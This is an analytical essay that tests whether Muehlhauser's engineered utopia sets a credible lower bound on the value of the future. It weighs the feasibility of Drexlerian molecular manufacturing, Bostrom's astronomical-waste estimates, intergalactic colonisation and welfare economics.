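Molecular manufacturing is the part of Muehlhauser's utopia that has had the most engineering work, and his promise of abundance rests on it. Drexler's *Nanosystems* outlines a factory that would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a solid object of about 1 kg, roughly 20 cm across, in about an hour. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the factory would work like this:

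1. Sorting machinery picks the right molecules out of the solution and turns them the right way round.
2. Mills, which repeat one operation over and over on a moving line, build the molecules up into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across.
3. Small robot arms join the blocks into larger parts, larger arms join those parts, and so on until the product is finished.

The factory has only ten stages, but if each stage joined a thousand pieces into one, together they could combine 10³⁰ atoms, which is more than a car contains.

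The factory would weigh about 1 kg, so if it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour. The bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes, which shows that a system can make its own weight in products this fast, although bacteria can't make products out of diamond.

We can check whether the arms would be fast enough. Drexler's arm contains about four million atoms, and he expects such arms to perform about a million operations a second. If each operation adds one atom, an arm adds its own weight in atoms every four seconds, or 900 times its weight in an hour. To add the factory's weight in an hour, arms would need to make up only about 1/900 of that weight, even if they did all the work. If they were a hundred times slower, they would need to make up about a ninth, leaving the rest for power, cooling and control.

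Drexler is more cautious in his opening chapter, where, as Rintamaki notes, he claims only that such systems could assemble 1 kg in 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

### How much a tiny arm would shake

Chemists doubted Drexler's ideas before he published *Nanosystems*. In Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), Robert Silby, a chemistry professor at MIT, complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts when they actually vibrate and bend. This is a good objection because heat makes everything shake, and an arm that shakes too much will put atoms in the wrong place.

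The size of the effect is easy to estimate:

σ = √(k_B·T / s)

Here σ is the typical distance the arm's tip strays in any one direction, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, k_B·T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres.

Suppose the arm makes a mistake whenever its tip is more than 0.15 nanometres off to the side, which is about the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The chance of this is

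P = exp(−0.15² / 2σ²)

with σ in nanometres. It comes to between one and two in a trillion, close to the error rate of one in a trillion that Drexler gives.

The error rate is extremely sensitive to stiffness. An arm half as stiff would make a mistake about once in 800,000 operations, and one twice as stiff about once in 10²⁴. An engineer who needs one error in a trillion should therefore aim for well over 10 newtons per metre. Drexler explains, in a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, that he made the arms "thick and stubby" for this reason.

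In the same account he writes that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place", which can't be right. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so with one mistake per trillion atoms, about 50 trillion would be in the wrong place.

That need not ruin the product. A diamond block a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 180 billion atoms, so about 84% of such blocks would be perfect. If the factory could detect the faulty blocks, it could throw them away before building them into anything larger.

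All of this only deals with shaking. The tip can be in exactly the right place and the wrong reaction can still happen.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley made that objection in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms nearby, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them, and there isn't room for that many. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems and considered both fundamental.

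In letters collected as the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler answered that he had never proposed to handle individual atoms with fingers. He proposed to hold a reactive molecule in the right position and let ordinary chemistry happen there. He and several colleagues also pointed out that the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids in a set order, couldn't work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems.

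The ribosome is good evidence that a molecular machine can build things precisely, but it gives little support for the factory's performance, because it joins only about 20 amino acids a second and makes a mistake every few thousand. Cells copy their DNA much more accurately, with roughly one mistake per billion letters after repairs, but that error rate is still about a thousand times higher than Drexler's figure.

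Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that the ones we know of work in water, and that life has never made a silicon crystal or steel. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems*, which describes arms that work without water or enzymes. Drexler had the better argument on the general question, because Smalley claimed that the machines were impossible but didn't show it. Smalley's question about the chemistry was harder to answer, because in 2003 nobody had experiments that could settle it.

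### Black boxes

Richard Jones, a British physicist, is a more careful critic. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he writes that Drexler's *Nanosystems* has no obvious errors and doesn't obviously break any physical laws. He also accepts cells as proof that some kind of advanced nanotechnology is possible. But he complains that Drexler leaves many vital parts as "black boxes", describing what they do but not how they do it.

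Jones also thinks supporters underestimate how strongly tiny surfaces stick together and how violently heat shakes small parts, particularly outside a very cold vacuum. Rintamaki replies that Drexler rigorously addresses several of Jones's criticisms, including the one about shaking. Judging by the calculation above, Rintamaki is right about shaking. But that doesn't fill in the black boxes, and Rintamaki himself writes that people don't yet understand even the four-million-atom arm well.

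In a discussion below Jones's post, Chris Phoenix argued that for many applications the choice of chemistry doesn't matter much and that engineering design is more important. Philip Moriarty, a physicist whose work involves moving atoms, strongly disagreed. On many surfaces, atoms rearrange when neighbouring atoms are removed, so a plan that works on paper may fail after the first step. Moriarty seems right, because a machine that depends on a million reactions a second can't work without at least one workable reaction.

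A US National Research Council committee reviewed the question for Congress in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It concluded that the technical arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. People could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems, the committee found, but couldn't yet predict them with confidence. It left open how the work would turn out, comparing it both to Tsiolkovsky's ideas for rockets, which later proved practical, and to the still unbuilt space elevator. It recommended funding experiments.

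### What people have built

Progress was slow for a long time. Supporters published 65 computer-checked reaction sequences for building diamond and related materials. Moriarty received funding to try some of them in the laboratory from 2008. Writing in 2024, Rintamaki couldn't find any published experiments that had followed directly from those sequences.

Two papers from 2026 change the picture. Both come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. In the first, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. They stood tall molecules on one piece of silicon and held another above them. Each molecule had three legs, a rigid cage of atoms for a body, and a pair of carbon atoms on top with an iodine atom as a cap.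 They then did the following, at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the upper surface, so that carbon could bond there.
2. They used a voltage to knock the iodine cap off a molecule.
3. They switched off the voltage and brought the surface towards the molecule in tiny steps until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the two apart, and the carbon pair stayed on the surface.

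This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They drew an X with nine pairs and also added new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. Making two of these chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance that all four succeed. At the same average rate, a sequence of 100 transfers would succeed about once in 6,500 tries.

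In the companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of molecule without the protective layer of hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a version with shorter legs and with a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair, which gave it a stronger grip. This version pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above.

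Smalley's sticky fingers problem is therefore real, but chemists can adjust the stickiness by changing the tool or the surface. These experiments also largely resolve Moriarty's complaint, in the comments on Jones's post, that nobody had demonstrated a single step of the kind Drexler described.

These results are still very far from what Drexler proposed. A hundred successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which is 30 billion times Drexler's figure. The researchers also stopped to take a new picture after each tiny movement, so they worked far more slowly than a million operations a second. Nobody has used this method to make a gear or a motor, let alone an arm.

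The evidence isn't independent either. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both papers, and Blue and colleagues disclose that the company wants to sell the technology and that their data are not public. Other laboratories need to repeat the work.

### Would work if built, or can be built from here

A finished stone arch can stand for centuries, but an unfinished one can't support itself, so medieval builders held the stones up with a wooden frame until the last one was in place. Calculating the forces in a finished arch can show that it would stand, but not that anyone could build it.

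Drexler's calculations are mostly about the finished machinery. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, written by supporters, a nanofactory would itself be made of the kind of diamond-like parts it is supposed to make, so the first one would have to be built by some other means.

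Freitas and Merkle defend studying the finished machine first. Chemists can test their software on molecules they can already make, then use it on ones they can't. They also point out that scientists sometimes discover things by accident, but nobody has accidentally built a Saturn V rocket. This is a good reason to do the calculations, though it doesn't show how to build the machine.

Supporters disagree about how to build a working nanofactory. Drexler prefers to start with soft molecules like proteins and work towards harder materials, while Freitas and Merkle want to build with diamond directly. Jones thinks it is unclear how to get from soft materials to hard ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration reports that the first known attempt to describe a full experimental route to a working factory came out only in 2025.

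Muehlhauser's argument depends on both a feasible machine and a possible route to building it, but the machine doesn't have to be built by any particular date. Drexler's missed forecast therefore doesn't refute the argument. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he predicted in 1986 that people would have molecular assemblers within 30 years, and they didn't. A superintelligence could also follow a route that is much too long or complicated for human engineers.

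### How confidence combines

If a factory has ten necessary parts and we are 95% sure that each will work, the chance that they all work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, assuming the parts would fail for separate reasons. Someone who checks the parts one at a time can easily end up 95% sure of the whole factory by mistake.

One black box can lower our confidence in a model more than all the other parts combined. If we are 95% sure of each of nine parts but only 50% sure of the tenth, our confidence in the whole model falls to about 0.32. The best way to raise it is to work on the tenth part rather than the other nine.

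Alternative routes raise the chance of success, but less so if they share an assumption, as in the earlier example of five designs. If three independent routes each have a 0.4 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. But suppose all three rely on a premise that has a 0.5 chance of being true, and each independently has a 0.8 chance of working if it is. Each route still has a 0.4 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.496. The soft route and the diamond route may well share an assumption in this way, since both end with hard moving parts that have to survive the surface forces Jones worries about.

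A shared premise helps when we need everything to work at once. If we needed all three of those routes, the probability of success would be 0.4³ = 0.064 if they were independent, and 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 if they shared a premise. This matters for Muehlhauser because his utopia contains several things at once, and molecular manufacturing could make most of them easier. If it doesn't work, several of his examples become less feasible at the same time.

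If a model is probably but not certainly feasible, the bound it sets is also uncertain. Suppose we are 60% sure that a world worth 100 is feasible and 99% sure that a world worth 70 is. We can state both bounds with their probabilities, but the second is better for readers who want a "bare minimum".

### The four examples

Muehlhauser's examples each contain several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

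| Claim | Best evidence that it is feasible |
|---|---|
| Machines can detect damage without pain | Working instances |
| People can do the same | No known prohibition, and some partial instances |
| People need not age | No known prohibition, and some long-lived animals |
| People can keep backup copies of themselves | No known prohibition |
| Manufactured goods can be very cheap | A design with margins, but no proven route to it |
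| Everyone can have enough food | Farms |
| Simulated worlds can feel as real as this one | Working computers, but no design for the link to the senses |

Today's AI systems are a working example of machines that operate without suffering from pain, but people may need that suffering to pay attention to injuries. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic condition, has felt almost no pain in her life, and has often noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled the burning.

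The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build roughly what Muehlhauser describes. Many of his patients had lost feeling in their hands and feet through leprosy, so in the 1970s his team made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that triggered a light or a sound. The patients ignored these warnings, so the team switched to electric shocks. The patients then turned the system off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock, and Brand gave up.

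Painless warnings might still work despite his failure. People pull their hands off a hot stove by reflex before they feel anything, and a better system might extend such reflexes to every kind of injury. But nobody has a detailed design for this, so for humans the example relies on the fact that nothing we know of rules it out.

**Ageing and death.** The jellyfish is real, although biologists now call the species *Turritopsis dohrnii*. When an adult is starving or injured, it can shrink into a blob, settle on a surface and turn back into a polyp, the stage it grew from. The polyp then produces new jellyfish.

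This jellyfish can escape old age, but it isn't much use to us. It has no brain, and a person who dissolved and grew again from an early stage would lose everything they had learned. Bowhead whales are a better example because they are mammals with large brains, and scientists estimated that one was 211 years old. That supports a lower bound of perhaps two centuries of life, and a claim of anything longer would have to rest on a design instead of a living animal.

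The Nanofactory Collaboration suggests tiny medical robots that would replace damaged chromosomes in each cell. The factory would have to make these robots, so their feasibility can't be more certain than the factory's. Biologists might find another way to stop ageing, which would be a partly independent route.

People would also still have accidents. If everyone kept a young adult's risk of death, about 1 in 2,000 a year in a rich country, half of them would die within about 1,400 years. Muehlhauser therefore needs backup copies of people, which require whole brain emulation. Researchers have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is still a long way from a working copy. Brains are physical objects, and no known law rules out simulating one, but nobody has a design for an emulation that includes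 margins for error.

**Abundance.** This is the only example with a detailed design behind it, and the factory could be much slower than designed and still be fast enough. Even if it took a month to copy itself instead of an hour, 43 doublings would turn one factory into a tonne of factory for each of eight billion people in about three and a half years. This would take less carbon than people now burn as fossil fuel in a year. The design has a much smaller margin for accuracy, and there is still no complete route to it from today's technology.

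In *Engineering Utopia*, though, Muehlhauser claims more than the design supports. He writes that people could build "arbitrary structures" and make a banana without growing it. But Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, and Rintamaki describes the products as "non-edible". Muehlhauser also mentions self-replicating nanobots as an alternative to factories, but according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler has worked out small mobile assemblers in less detail than factories and is less certain about them.

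Farmers already produce roughly 3,000 kilocalories a day for every person alive, which is more than most people need, so a world without hunger doesn't require building food molecule by molecule. A safer lower bound could therefore leave out the diamond cars and still include enough food for everyone.

**Simulated worlds.** Muehlhauser bases these on the enormous computers that molecular manufacturing would make possible. Ordinary computers already draw convincing landscapes, and they will presumably get better without molecular factories. The difficult part is sending those landscapes directly to the brain. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, but they use about 20 electrodes on a nerve with around 30,000 fibres, and music often sounds bad through them. No one has a detailed design for stimulating all the senses this way at once.

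Dreams show that a brain can experience a whole world while the body lies still in the dark, so we at least know that the experience is possible. For people who existed as software, the link to the senses would be much simpler, because their senses would be software too. But then the example would depend on whole brain emulation, and there is no design for that either.

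## Put a value on the model

To turn a capability bound into a value bound, we have to choose a unit of value, and each unit carries an ethical assumption. If we measure a future by the number of lives in it, none of Muehlhauser's four examples improves it. Painless lives, cheap cars and simulated jungles don't add people, and an end to ageing makes lives longer rather than more numerous.

Counting lives assumes that an extra happy person makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. Counting years of life would reflect an end to ageing, but a year in agony would count as much as a year in good health. Health economists avoid this with the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. This unit can also reflect the absence of pain, if we accept that very different experiences can be measured on a single scale.

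The estimate should be pessimistic whatever the unit, for the same reason that a cautious rocket designer assumes slow exhaust. One simple way is to count a year in the imagined future as no better than a good year now.

### Bostrom's count

The best-known calculation of this kind uses lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks what it costs to put off settling the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. He first sets aside an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, because it assumes that people could make productive use of all the energy that stars now waste, and no known technology comes close. He then makes his own estimate:

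1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, which makes 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster.
3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and simulating the person's surroundings adds little.
4. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ people at any one time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

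A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom rounds this to 10²⁹, which is about three times too high, and later writes "more than 10²⁹".

The first input, 10¹³ stars, looks safe. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so 10¹³ is only 40 Milky Ways' worth, and the supercluster contains more than a hundred groups and clusters of galaxies.

The computing figure of 10⁴² operations per second comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and assumes advanced molecular manufacturing. To reach it on the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, a computer would have to perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹², so Bradbury's computer would have to be nearly 2,000 times more efficient. Each operation would still use roughly 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy for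 erasing one bit, which is well within the physical limit. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, which might reduce the figure by a factor of ten.

The brain figure is the least certain. Bostrom cautiously uses 10¹⁷, which is at the high end of the estimates he cites, but a copy of a brain may need more detail to behave like the original. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a detailed model of the brain's electrical activity would take about 10²² operations per second.

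If we assume chips no better than the H100, dim stars and the more demanding brain model, the total falls from 10³⁸ to about 5 × 10²⁸. That is more than nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower, but still enormous.

### If only biological people count

Bostrom repeats the calculation without simulations. He assumes an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological people, so the supercluster could hold 10²³. He gives no source for the 10¹⁰, but the Earth already supports more than eight billion people, and the fuel and electricity they use amount to less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. It is much less clear whether anyone could build places to live around all the other stars.

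The gap of 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁸ and 10²³ depends entirely on accepting that simulated people have experiences and that those experiences matter. With the more pessimistic inputs, the gap is still nearly six orders of magnitude.

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that simulated people matter could multiply 10³⁸ by 0.01 and get 10³⁶. This is a reasonable step in calculating an expected value, but it doesn't give a lower bound, because there is still a 99% chance that the simulated lives are worth nothing.

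Both totals also depend on how we count the value of lives. Bostrom assumes the lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because people commonly think most lives today are. He also assumes each life counts in full, regardless of how many other people exist or how far in the future it is lived. He allows some exceptions, such as when variety is part of what makes a world good. Each extra billion people may then add less variety, but the total value can still be huge if something else important to a good world keeps growing with the population.

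He adds that his conclusion can hold under "some degree" of discounting future goods, but at a constant rate that degree is tiny. The Virgo Cluster, the largest cluster in the region, is more than 50 million light years away, so any lives we could start there are more than 50 million years in the future. At a discount rate of a thousandth of one per cent a year, a life 50 million years from now counts for about 10⁻²¹⁷ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ of them are worth practically nothing. A rate that falls over time would reduce their value less.

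Bostrom uses his totals to argue for safety over speed. If galaxies remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of what people could have had. Raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point would roughly make up for that delay.

### Reaching the stars

Bostrom assumes that people could reach the stars he counts. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) test this assumption in *Eternity in six hours* and call their method exploratory engineering. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that anyone can perform.

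In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Electromagnetic guns then fire probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself.

Taking a planet apart is more plausible than it sounds because the collectors help to build more collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 gigawatts if a third of the sunlight becomes useful power. Armstrong and Sandberg use a tenth of that power to lift material off the planet, which is enough for about 33 kg a second. Half of that material is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 4 kg per square metre. They allow five years for processing, in which time the first square kilometre yields more than 600 others. At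 that rate of growth, the collectors surround the Sun after about six rounds, or 30 years. Their more careful simulation gives 31 years. If processing took 50 years instead of five, the job would take at most about three centuries.

The launch then needs surprisingly little energy:

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
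|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg partly base their 30-gram replicator on acorns, which weigh as little as a gram and can build an oak tree. Nobody has designed a replicator that light for asteroids, so their upper figure of 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design, is the more cautious choice. With that figure, collecting the energy takes about 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket.

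They consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. Their fission rocket releases 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. If it released only 50%, each probe would have to weigh about 3,500 tonnes, a hundred times more, and the launch would need about two days of sunlight. A fission rocket also can't shrink to a few grams as it burns its fuel, because a chain reaction in uranium needs most of a kilogram even in ideal conditions. The 500-tonne version avoids this problem.

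At these speeds, hitting even a tiny grain of dust would destroy a probe. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed for each of the most distant galaxies from 31 to more than 700 trillion. But the Virgo Cluster is about 250 times closer than those galaxies, and by the same formula two probes would probably still be enough. So they seem too pessimistic in thinking that this much dust would make it hard to leave our local group of galaxies.

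The design suits simulated settlers better than biological ones. In principle, one gram of diamond could store the brain data of everyone in Britain. Bostrom's more cautious count assumes biological people, who would need a more ambitious design, either a ship of thousands of tonnes or machines that could grow them on arrival from stored genetic information.

If crossing space is this easy, aliens could have done it too. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set off two billion years ago. Nobody has seen one, perhaps because there are no aliens within range, or perhaps because some unknown limit stops machines from surviving such journeys. If people could never leave the solar system, Bostrom's figures would fall to 10²⁵ simulated people or 10¹⁰ biological ones.

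### Objections to the totals

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better. He objects that totals like these describe feasible populations, the number of people the universe could hold, whereas our decisions should depend on how many people we should expect to exist.

The possible total and the expected total can be very different. One published estimate for the Milky Way multiplies 10²⁵ lives per century by 10¹¹ centuries to get 10³⁶ lives. But if humanity has a 20% risk of extinction every century, the expected number of further centuries is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4, and the expected total falls to 4 × 10²⁵ lives. Even this is too high, because it assumes the galaxy is full from the start. Crossing the Milky Way takes at least 100,000 years, and with this risk,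 the chance of surviving that long is about one in 10⁹⁷.

Thorstad adds that people may not fill the space they have. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Settlers might also spread slowly. If they spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving to a star five light years away, they advance at 0.5% of the speed of light. Thorstad puts this speed into a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who had assumed 10%. In Tarsney's version, reducing extinction risk does more good than spending the same money on global health if later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. With slower settlers, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

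The usual reply is that the risk might not stay high. In the Milky Way example, even a 1% chance of permanent safety would leave an expected 10³⁴ lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) gives an expected total of about 10³⁰, most of them digital, and about 10²⁸ even under extremely pessimistic assumptions about people spreading through space. The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the small probability that someone assigns to a future unlike anything we have experienced.

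The feasible population is the right quantity for a best-case bound, so none of this refutes one. Thorstad's objections apply when somebody uses 10³⁸ as a reason to spend money on one thing rather than another. The ethical objections he lists but doesn't pursue are more damaging to the bound. One is that we do good by making people happy, but not by creating happy people. If so, a supercluster full of new people might add nothing to the value of the future, even if we were certain it was feasible.

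### Spending the same energy twice

The values of everything a star could provide can't simply be added up, because some of its uses conflict. For example, a swarm that caught all of the Sun's light could support 10²⁵ simulated lives, but it would leave the Earth dark and frozen, so the total couldn't also include ten billion people living comfortably there. This conflict is easy to fix because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The swarm could let that much through and still support almost as many simulated people.

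Other combinations require larger tradeoffs. If the simulated people wanted surroundings that took as much computing as their minds, only half as many of them could exist. Bostrom avoids this by assuming that convincing surroundings take little computing, but someone who adds Muehlhauser's endless simulated worlds to Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives may be counting the same computers twice.

We can add two values only if a single budget of energy and matter covers both uses. Otherwise, it is safer to take the larger value. If one use of a star is worth 100 and another is worth 70, the star can provide at least 100. To claim 170, we would have to show that neither use needs what the other consumes.

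### Picking the highest estimate

The optimizer's curse can mislead people who set value bounds as well as agents choosing between options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated how far we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimated value.

If three visions of the future are each worth 100 and our estimates are typically off by 20 in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 117 on average and will exceed 100 seven times out of eight. If we publish it as a lower bound, we will usually be wrong. In a later correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because the vision with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one.

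The problem gets worse when we multiply estimates, as Bostrom does. Suppose an enthusiast has three published guesses for each of four inputs, every guess is typically off by a factor of ten, and the enthusiast always picks the most favourable. Each input will be too favourable by about 0.85 orders of magnitude on average. Multiplying the four inputs typically makes the result about 2,400 times too high. Bostrom deserves some credit for rejecting the estimate of 10⁴⁶.

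*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, gives hierarchical Bayesian analysis as the standard treatment. In effect, this moves each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and moves less reliable estimates further. If futures of some kind are worth 100 on average and typically vary by 10, and our estimates are off by 20, we should keep only a fifth of any difference from the average (10² divided by 10² + 20²), so an estimate of 150 should come down to 110. A simpler precaution is to choose the reference model for its feasibility, before working out which model has the highest value.

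### Wealth and welfare

Muehlhauser's abundance example raises a different problem, because it describes what people would own, not how well their lives would go. Drexler expects molecular manufacturing to make most people feel that they have "enough", so they will care little about differences in income and have less reason to fight. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calls this wishful thinking. He writes that most economists gave up long ago on the idea that people will be satisfied once they reach some level of wealth. People with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be poor by comparison and would struggle to catch up.

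One of his readers, for example, said he would have been better off in 1970, despite today's cheap consumer goods, because land and education have become much more expensive. A molecular factory could make a house cheaply, but it couldn't make more land near the centre of London or let everyone into the most exclusive university.

Muehlhauser seems to agree with Hanson about human nature. In *Engineering Utopia* he writes that people have always wanted more than the universe gives them by default, and he treats this as a reason for optimism. Hanson's argument also doesn't show that wealth is useless, since a family that wants a bigger house may still be much better off than one with no house.

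Surveys support something in between. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, but that their day-to-day mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021, using reports that people made on their phones during the day. In 2023 he, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data and concluded that mood keeps improving with income for most people, and levels off at around $100,000 only among the unhappiest 15 to 20%.

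These comparisons don't prove that money makes people happier, since happier people may find it easier to earn. But a study of Swedish lottery winners found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for at least a decade, with a smaller effect on how happy they felt.

Satisfaction seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of income, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 helps about as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Some of the benefit may come from being richer than other people, in which case making everybody richer would achieve less than these surveys suggest. No survey covers people a thousand times richer than today's Americans. A cautious estimate should therefore count only the benefit of bringing poor people up to incomes that already exist, and assign no value to further wealth, such as diamond cars.

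Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, when he observed that Bill Gates didn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he thought future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into well-being, especially by extending healthy life.

### Extra years for people now alive

Counting only the healthy years that existing people would gain gives a much lower bound, but it doesn't require us to value creating new people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at a young adult's level. He also considers a case in which people gain only 20 years.

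He uses these figures to calculate the highest risk of killing everyone that would be worth taking to get superintelligence at once. If the alternative is never to build it, and all that matters is the average life expectancy of people now alive, the limit is 97% using the 1,400-year figure and 33% using the 60-year figure. The difference shows why it is dangerous to slip an optimistic value into such a calculation.

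Twenty extra years for each of eight billion people comes to 160 billion years of life. This is less speculative than most of Muehlhauser's examples. World life expectancy is about 73, and many people already reach 93, although no country's average is that high. An even safer bound would give everyone Japan's life expectancy. That would add roughly eight years for the average 30-year-old, using medicine that already exists.

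| Bound | Size in years of life | What has to be feasible | What we have to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive lives as long as people in Japan | 6 × 10¹⁰ | Spreading existing medicine and living standards | Longer lives |
| Everyone now alive gains 20 healthy years | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | Better treatment of age-related disease | Longer lives |
| Nobody now alive ages | 10¹³ | Stopping ageing completely | Very long lives |
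| Biological people fill the supercluster | 10²⁵ per century | Travel between galaxies, and homes around 10¹³ stars | Creating new people, even in the distant future |
| Simulated people fill the supercluster | 10⁴⁰ per century | Travel between galaxies, whole brain emulation and star-powered computers | Creating new people, even in the distant future and in simulations |

Someone who doubts that simulated people feel anything has to exclude only the last row of the table, but someone who sees no value in creating new people has to exclude the last two, which contain nearly all the years.

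The 20-year bound still assumes that the treatments reach everyone. If only the richest tenth of the world could get them, the total would fall from 160 billion years to 16 billion.

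## Judge the bound when the outcome may be unlike the model

Every row of that table counts years lived by people, biological or simulated. Muehlhauser expects the real outcome to be much less human than his model. It might provide the same goods by other means, or contain goods that no human could have. People might also come to judge futures by a different standard, under which his examples look worse than they do today.

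The bound usually still holds if the outcome comes about by different means than the model describes. Clarke's satellites work without their crews, and a world without hunger is just as good if the food comes from farms instead of molecular factories. The exception is when the means are part of what makes the outcome good. For example, someone who takes a taxi to the finish line of a marathon hasn't run a marathon. Anyone who replaces part of the model therefore has to check whether people valued that part for itself.

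### Goods that humans cannot have

Muehlhauser hints at such goods in *Engineering Utopia* by quoting a letter that Bostrom wrote in the voice of a future person. The person describes a "wide and deep" consciousness and a life built up over a million years. None of Muehlhauser's four examples depends on anything like this.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider how much better than humans a digital mind could be at turning resources into well-being. The answer depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers have three main accounts: having pleasant experiences, getting what you want, and having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not you enjoy them. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could do better:

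| Way to gain welfare | How it would work | Accounts of well-being it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | People can copy software as fast as they can build computers | All three |
| Cost of living | A digital mind needs no housing, food or medicine | All three |
| Speed | A mind could live thousands of years in one calendar year | All three |
| More frequent pleasure | Boredom and hunger need not ration enjoyment | Pleasure |
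| More intense pleasure | Joys could be as strong as the worst pains, or stronger | Pleasure |
| Cheap wants | A mind could want only that at least fourteen stars exist | Getting what you want |
| Strong wants | A mind could want things more strongly than any human does | Getting what you want |
| Greater goods | Friendships could be deeper and projects more ambitious | Goods such as knowledge |
| Size of mind | Tiny or enormous minds might use resources better than human-sized ones | All three |

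They imagine that the energy supporting one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so a bound based on human lives would include less than 1% of the life that energy could support.

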